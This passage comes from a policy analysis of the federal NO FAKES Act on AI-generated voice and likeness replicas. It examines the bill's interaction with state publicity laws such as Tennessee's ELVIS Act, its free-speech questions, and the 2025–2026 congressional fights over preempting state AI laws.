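Rothman argues that the NO FAKES Act would add to what she calls the "identity thicket," in which several laws give different people conflicting claims to control one person's name, voice or likeness. She is concerned about who can give permission to use them, as well as how many statutes a lawyer must read.

Suppose a Nashville singer signs away her Tennessee publicity rights to a management company. She would keep her new federal right, because the federal bill would bar her from selling it. If she then licensed a studio to use an AI version of her voice in a film, the studio would have permission under federal law, but the company could still sue it under the ELVIS Act. The studio could argue that the federal license overrides the state claim, but the saving clause makes that difficult. A cautious studio would get permission from both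 the singer and the company.

Copyright owners may also have claims. Rothman told the House subcommittee that courts have generally rejected a singer's publicity claim when a label licenses an existing recording for use in a new song, but have often allowed such claims when a company reuses a performance in a different setting, such as a commercial. An AI performance based on old recordings could resemble either situation. The bill would let a studio keep using replicas it made during a license after the license expires. Rothman asks whether a performer's later replicas could infringe the copyright in those earlier ones.

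The sponsors would probably reply that the bill would stop states from adding new claims over replicas in songs and films, and would give platforms one federal takedown procedure to follow. *Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing from Multiple Sectors* (2026), from the recording industry's trade group, RIAA, describes the result as "one national rule" that would reduce litigation. RIAA is right that prompt removals could keep many disputes out of court, but "one national rule" is inaccurate because the bill leaves the ELVIS Act and most older state laws in place.

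A studio that distributes films nationwide would have to follow both the federal act and the strictest state law that still applied. Sheffner warned in 2024 that a federal statute that did not preempt state laws would only worsen the patchwork. The Motion Picture Association is nevertheless listed as a supporter of the 2026 bill. It may have decided that limits on future state laws and clear federal exclusions were worth another layer of rules.

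Rothman is therefore right about existing state law, and the sponsors have a good argument about future state law. Federal copyright law displaces equivalent state rights, while federal trademark law operates alongside state trademark law, and plaintiffs often sue under both. In states with older publicity claims, the NO FAKES Act would resemble trademark law. If it passed, court filings would show whether plaintiffs relied on the federal claim alone or routinely added state ones.

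### Is the cut-off date fair to states that legislated later?

Rothman complains that the date treats states unequally by favoring those that "rushed into the fray." The main argument for the date is that people relied on the older laws when they signed contracts and made plans, and displacing those laws would take away rights they already held. Later states also had some warning, because the date has been in the Senate bill since July 2024. But a state legislature had little reason to leave its residents unprotected because of a bill that Congress might never pass.

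People in the later states would still gain the federal right and would lose only what their own law offered beyond it. If two states each guaranteed $20,000 to a private person whose replica appears in a film without consent, but one passed its law in 2024 and the other in 2026, a victim in the first state could still seek the $20,000. A victim in the second might get only the federal minimum of $5,000 from an individual who posted the film.

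The January 2025 cutoff would also constrain the states that acted early, since the bill could displace any new rights Tennessee added after that date. Representative Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, told the Los Angeles hearing that even senior engineers at OpenAI could not predict what AI would look like in a year. If so, limiting all 50 states to claims that existed at the cutoff is risky. Congress would have to fix any gaps itself, and it has been considering versions of this bill since 2023.

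A court might still uphold the January 2, 2025, cutoff. The Clean Air Act lets a state seek permission to set its own vehicle-emission standards only if it had adopted such standards before March 30, 1966, and California is the only state that qualifies. In 2024, a federal appeals court rejected other states' constitutional challenge to that arrangement. But California's severe smog gave Congress a reason to treat it differently, and the NO FAKES sponsors have not given a comparable reason for their date.

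More evidence could show how much it matters that the federal bill treats early and later state laws differently, but it could not settle whether that is fair. Lawmakers could start by listing what each later state law provides that the federal bill does not. Congress could then end the unequal treatment by letting every state exceed the federal standard, as the Copyright Office recommends, or by overriding the early laws too, as Sheffner asked.

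### Would one speech standard protect speakers better than many?

Ramsey and Sheffner argue that speakers are safer when they know the rules in advance. Lower courts use at least five tests to decide when the First Amendment defeats a publicity claim. Under one test, courts consider whether the work transforms the person's identity into something new. Under another, they consider whether its main purpose is to comment or to exploit the person's fame. A realistic AI portrayal of a dead president in a serious drama might fail the first test and pass the second. Sheffner reported that people routinely write to studios to demand payment for a portrayal or insist that it requires their consent. A clear exemption lets a studio reject such demands, while a small filmmaker facing an uncertain test may pay or drop the project.

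But a national rule could be clear and still restrict too much speech. The First Amendment fully protects films, songs and video games even when companies sell them for profit. A law that restricts them because of their content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

Ramsey doubted that the 2023 draft could pass because it used one claim to address several harms. Replicas can deceive the public, humiliate people in fake pornography, take work from performers, or deprive people of licensing fees. Each harm calls for different limits. Labeling a video as AI-made may prevent deception, but it does little for a woman shown in a fake sex scene. A rule to protect performers' jobs might reasonably end at death, since dead people cannot lose work. Ramsey therefore proposed separate claims with separate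 defenses. She thought a claim limited to deceptive impersonation could survive strict scrutiny.

Later drafts addressed some of her concerns. They added a takedown system with a safe harbor, and the 2026 bill lets users contest removals. But that bill still relies mainly on a single right, does not require proof that anyone was deceived, and extends protection after death. The objection that the right is too broad therefore still has force, although a court would have to judge the current text, which has a longer list of exclusions.

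The takedown rules create a separate conflict between speakers and victims. Crabtree-Ireland wanted removed material to stay down and opposed a counter-notice process like the one in copyright law. He wrote that users had often answered SAG-AFTRA's copyright complaints with baseless counter-notices, betting that the union would not pay to sue. Ramsey considered counter-notices essential because people may file false complaints or try to remove legitimate news and parody. The 2026 bill allows counter-notices, but the process is demanding, which puts the bill closer to Crabtree-Ireland's position.

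A well-drafted federal standard that replaced state law would probably protect speakers better than the current mix of laws. The NO FAKES Act is not such a standard, because it preserves older state claims and its exclusions do not apply to them. It would protect speakers from some future state laws, but in many states it would also expose them to a new federal claim.

Even under a federal statute, judges in different circuits could apply different First Amendment tests to the same federal claim until the Supreme Court chose one. As Moyer notes, the Court has decided only one right of publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), in which a television station broadcast a human cannonball's entire act without his consent. The Court ruled that the First Amendment did not bar his claim, but that ruling gives little guidance on an AI replica performing something new.

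Evidence on takedowns could come sooner, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules have applied to platforms since May 2026. Records of how often platforms remove lawful material under that law and how quickly they restore it would help test the Electronic Frontier Foundation's warning about censorship. They would be an imperfect guide, because parody and political commentary are much harder to judge than most intimate images.

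## The 2025 and 2026 fight over preempting state AI laws

While Dean and her co-sponsors were working on voice and likeness bills, other members of Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium in their 2025 budget bill, and the Senate removed it. President Trump renewed the effort by executive order that December. By the summer of 2026, senators were discussing whether to include the NO FAKES Act in a larger preemption deal.

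### The House moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on May 13, 2025. For ten years, it would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* points out that they would have had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce.

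The full House passed the budget bill 215 to 214 on May 22, after some changes to the clause. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the final House version covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce. It exempted criminal penalties and laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy. General laws that treated AI like comparable technology could also stay in force, so a state could have kept applying an ordinary consumer-protection statute to a company that used AI.

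The House clause did not mention voice or likeness, and senators disagreed about whether it would cover the ELVIS Act. Amy Klobuchar, a NO FAKES sponsor, said a moratorium would "stop all of that," referring to the Tennessee law and others like it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, said his version would not affect copyright laws such as Tennessee's, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). His statement offered little reassurance because the ELVIS Act is a right of publicity law, not a copyright law.

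Most of the ELVIS Act would probably have survived the proposed moratorium. MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* noted that the moratorium targeted laws on AI models and did not mention laws on the content those models produce. The act's broadest provision, which covers publishing someone's voice, regulates content and does not single out AI. The House exemption for criminal law would have covered the act's misdemeanor penalty. Courts also presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law unless it makes that clear. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* expected that this presumption might lead courts to read an ambiguous clause narrowly.

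Tennessee's provision on tools was at greater risk of preemption because it makes people who distribute certain software liable for damages. A company sued over a voice-cloning app could plausibly have argued that the law restricted an AI system. The state could have answered that the provision covers any technology, not just AI, but even if the company lost, the dispute could have delayed a singer's case for years.

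### Blackburn's objection

On May 21, 2025, the day before the House vote, Marsha Blackburn chaired a Senate hearing on the NO FAKES Act. She called the ELVIS Act "our first generation of the No Fakes Act" and said Tennessee needed its protections. Until Congress passed something "federally preemptive," she said, "we can't call for a moratorium on those things." The remarks appear in Lima-Strong's *Transcript: Senate Holds Hearing On AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act* (2025).

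Two of the five witnesses also opposed the moratorium. Christen Price of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation thought it would signal to AI companies that they could do whatever they wanted in the meantime. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports said that states had led the way on privacy, self-driving cars and the copying of performers' identities. YouTube's head of music policy, Suzana Carlos, took no position on the moratorium in her opening statement but praised NO FAKES for "supplanting the need for a patchwork of inconsistent legal frameworks." Supporters of the moratorium also complained of a patchwork.

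### How the Senate rejected the moratorium

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority but requires its provisions to affect federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws would not have qualified, so in June 2025 Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that the new language held $42 billion "hostage." Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, report that the version senators finally voted on had a narrower condition, tied to a $500 million infrastructure program.

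OpenAI and Google had argued for blocking state regulation because differing rules could hamper innovation. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress the job of regulating interstate commerce. He had a point about companies that offer one product nationwide, but the moratorium would not have given them one national rule. Where no federal law applied, they would have had no AI-specific rules except those that fell under the moratorium's exceptions.

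The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made that its main complaint and called the proposal "a great congressional inaction." Some conservatives objected for a different reason. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called Cruz's provision "federal overreach," according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told the newspaper that new problems would probably appear over ten years and state legislators had to be able to respond. On June 18, Blackburn and Cantwell appeared together against the provision with Tennessee's Republican attorney general and Washington's Democratic one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025).

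Blackburn then tried to compromise. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a version that would have lasted five years instead of ten and exempted state laws on children's online safety and publicity rights. For one day, she was willing to suspend other state AI laws without a federal replacement, as long as laws like the ELVIS Act stayed in force.

To keep the exemption, a state law could not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) argued that this test made it easier for technology companies to escape accountability. About 140 advocacy groups warned in an open letter that companies could use the vague standard to challenge nearly any state law in court. Tennessee's provision on tools applies to all technology on paper, but most of the tools that can clone a singer's voice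 use AI, so a developer could have called the burden disproportionate.

Conservatives were also unhappy. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, said he had called Blackburn to urge her to strike the moratorium. She abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1 on July 1. Thom Tillis, another NO FAKES sponsor, cast the only vote to keep the provision. Perrigo and Chow quote a person with knowledge of the matter who said Tillis's vote, cast after 4 a.m., may have been a mistake.

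The lopsided vote exaggerates opposition to the moratorium. Republican supporters gave up once they saw they lacked the votes, so many senators who voted to strike it may have supported it. A November 2025 report from the Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes its failure to how its drafters had to fit it into reconciliation rather than to near-unanimous support for state AI laws. Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium on July 4, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*.

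### Opposing the moratorium and supporting NO FAKES

Blackburn's position at the May hearing was consistent. The moratorium would have suspended state laws without creating a federal claim to replace them. NO FAKES would displace some state claims over digital replicas, mostly newer ones, but would give everyone a federal claim.

A singer might want to sue the maker of an app that clones her voice. If a court had decided that the moratorium covered Tennessee's provision on tools, she could not have used that provision until 2035, and existing federal law would rarely have helped her. Under NO FAKES, she would keep her Tennessee claim and could add a federal one if the app met the bill's test for tools. A legislator who cares most about whether victims can sue therefore has good reason to treat the two proposals differently.

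A legislator who cares most about state power might oppose both the moratorium and NO FAKES. NO FAKES covers a much narrower subject, but its limits on new state claims have no end date, while the moratorium would have expired after ten years. Someone who mainly wants uniform rules for companies could support both, although NO FAKES would make them only partly uniform.

### Dean's record

Dean voted against the budget bill on May 22, 2025, as did every other House Democrat who voted, and again on July 3, when the House approved the Senate's version. Neither vote shows what she thought of the moratorium, because Democrats opposed the tax and spending bill for many other reasons and the Senate's version no longer included the moratorium. The House held no separate floor vote on the moratorium, and Dean does not sit on the committee that drafted it.

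The Republicans' votes are also hard to interpret. María Elvira Salazar, Dean's partner on all four likeness bills, voted for the May version. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia also voted for it, but later said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

Dean does not appear to have commented publicly on the moratorium, the December 2025 executive order or the 2026 preemption bills specifically. Her bills are the best evidence of her views. The first left state law alone and the later ones do not, so she evidently accepts some preemption when Congress creates a federal right at the same time. Her bills do not show what she would accept in a general AI bill.

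### The executive order and the White House recommendations

Despite the 99-to-1 vote, Cruz said in September 2025 that the moratorium was "not at all dead," according to Biometric Update. The same month, Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced H.R. 5388, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which paired a national AI framework with a temporary moratorium on certain state laws that restrict AI models and systems. House Republican leaders also considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December.

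Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, much as Cruz had proposed in June. The order could not override a state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do that, so the ELVIS Act and the other state laws stayed in force.

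The order also directed White House advisers to draft a national framework for Congress to enact. It listed subjects on which the framework should not preempt state law, including child safety and a state's own use of AI. The list did not include likeness laws, though the advisers could add other subjects.

In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations, which urged Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to consider federal protection against unauthorized digital replicas, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) cites the recommendations as support for the bill. They did endorse the bill's basic idea, which offered performers more than the moratorium had. But they also proposed barring states from penalizing AI developers for what other people unlawfully do with their models.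 Depending on the wording, Congress could use that proposal to limit Tennessee's provision on tools, a provision NO FAKES would preserve.

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025 and maintains that no president or agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

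### The preemption bills of 2026

In March 2026, Blackburn released a discussion draft that combined limits on state AI laws with protections for children online and the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital replicas. The draft followed the approach she had described at the 2025 hearing, in which Congress writes federal protections before it limits state laws or at the same time.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a House draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft should not affect most likeness laws, because a rule against publishing a cloned song does not regulate how a company develops a model. Its effect on laws that hold toolmakers liable is less clear and would depend on how the final text defined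 development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft's critics included a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, lawmakers in both parties were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026) cautioned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that the process might not be quick. Later that month, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) found only one AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the November midterms, a modest one on electricity costs.

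### NO FAKES in the Senate and the House

The NO FAKES Act got further than any of the general preemption bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, with Cruz voting for it. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, the bill went onto the Senate calendar on June 24, which made it eligible for a vote by the full Senate.

That summer, senators discussed combining NO FAKES with AI preemption and children's online safety in one package. Supporters of preemption could offer protections that many Democrats and state officials wanted, and supporters of NO FAKES could attach their bill to one the White House cared about. But opponents of preemption would then have opposed NO FAKES too. Cruz reportedly failed to help broker an agreement, and in an Oval Office meeting he told Trump that the package had no realistic path through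 the Senate.

Cruz later explained his reasoning in remarks collected by PolitiQuote's *I don't see a path that \[No Fakes\] actually gets to pass*. He said the bill needed 60 votes and he did not know of a single Democrat who supported it. PolitiQuote identifies the bill as NO FAKES, almost certainly by mistake, since two Democrats, Coons and Klobuchar, sponsor it. Cruz's description fits the larger package.

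On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass NO FAKES on its own by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects, and Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, reports that he raised free-speech concerns and asked whether the bill might cover AI-generated images like those Trump shares on social media, or satire from sites like The Onion. The bill's exclusions for satire and parody would often protect such posts in court, but might not stop platforms from taking them down.

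Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and targeted scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is," pointing to its hearings and committee work. Cruz offered to keep working with Blackburn but did not withdraw his objection. He objected again on November 17, also on First Amendment grounds.

His stated reason was unrelated to state law, so changing the preemption clause would not necessarily win him over. The sponsors could narrow the bill to meet his concerns or ask Senate leaders to schedule an ordinary vote. An ordinary vote would take floor time and probably require 60 votes to end debate, but one senator could not block it alone.

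The House has not voted on its version, H.R. 8915, which appears to have made no progress since Salazar and Dean introduced it in May 2026. Both versions will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless one passes first. If they expire, the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill without Tillis, who did not run for another term.

The next Congress may be more interested in a general AI law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the Democrats' midterm gains could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state AI laws. Negotiators would then have to decide again whether likeness laws belong in the same bill.
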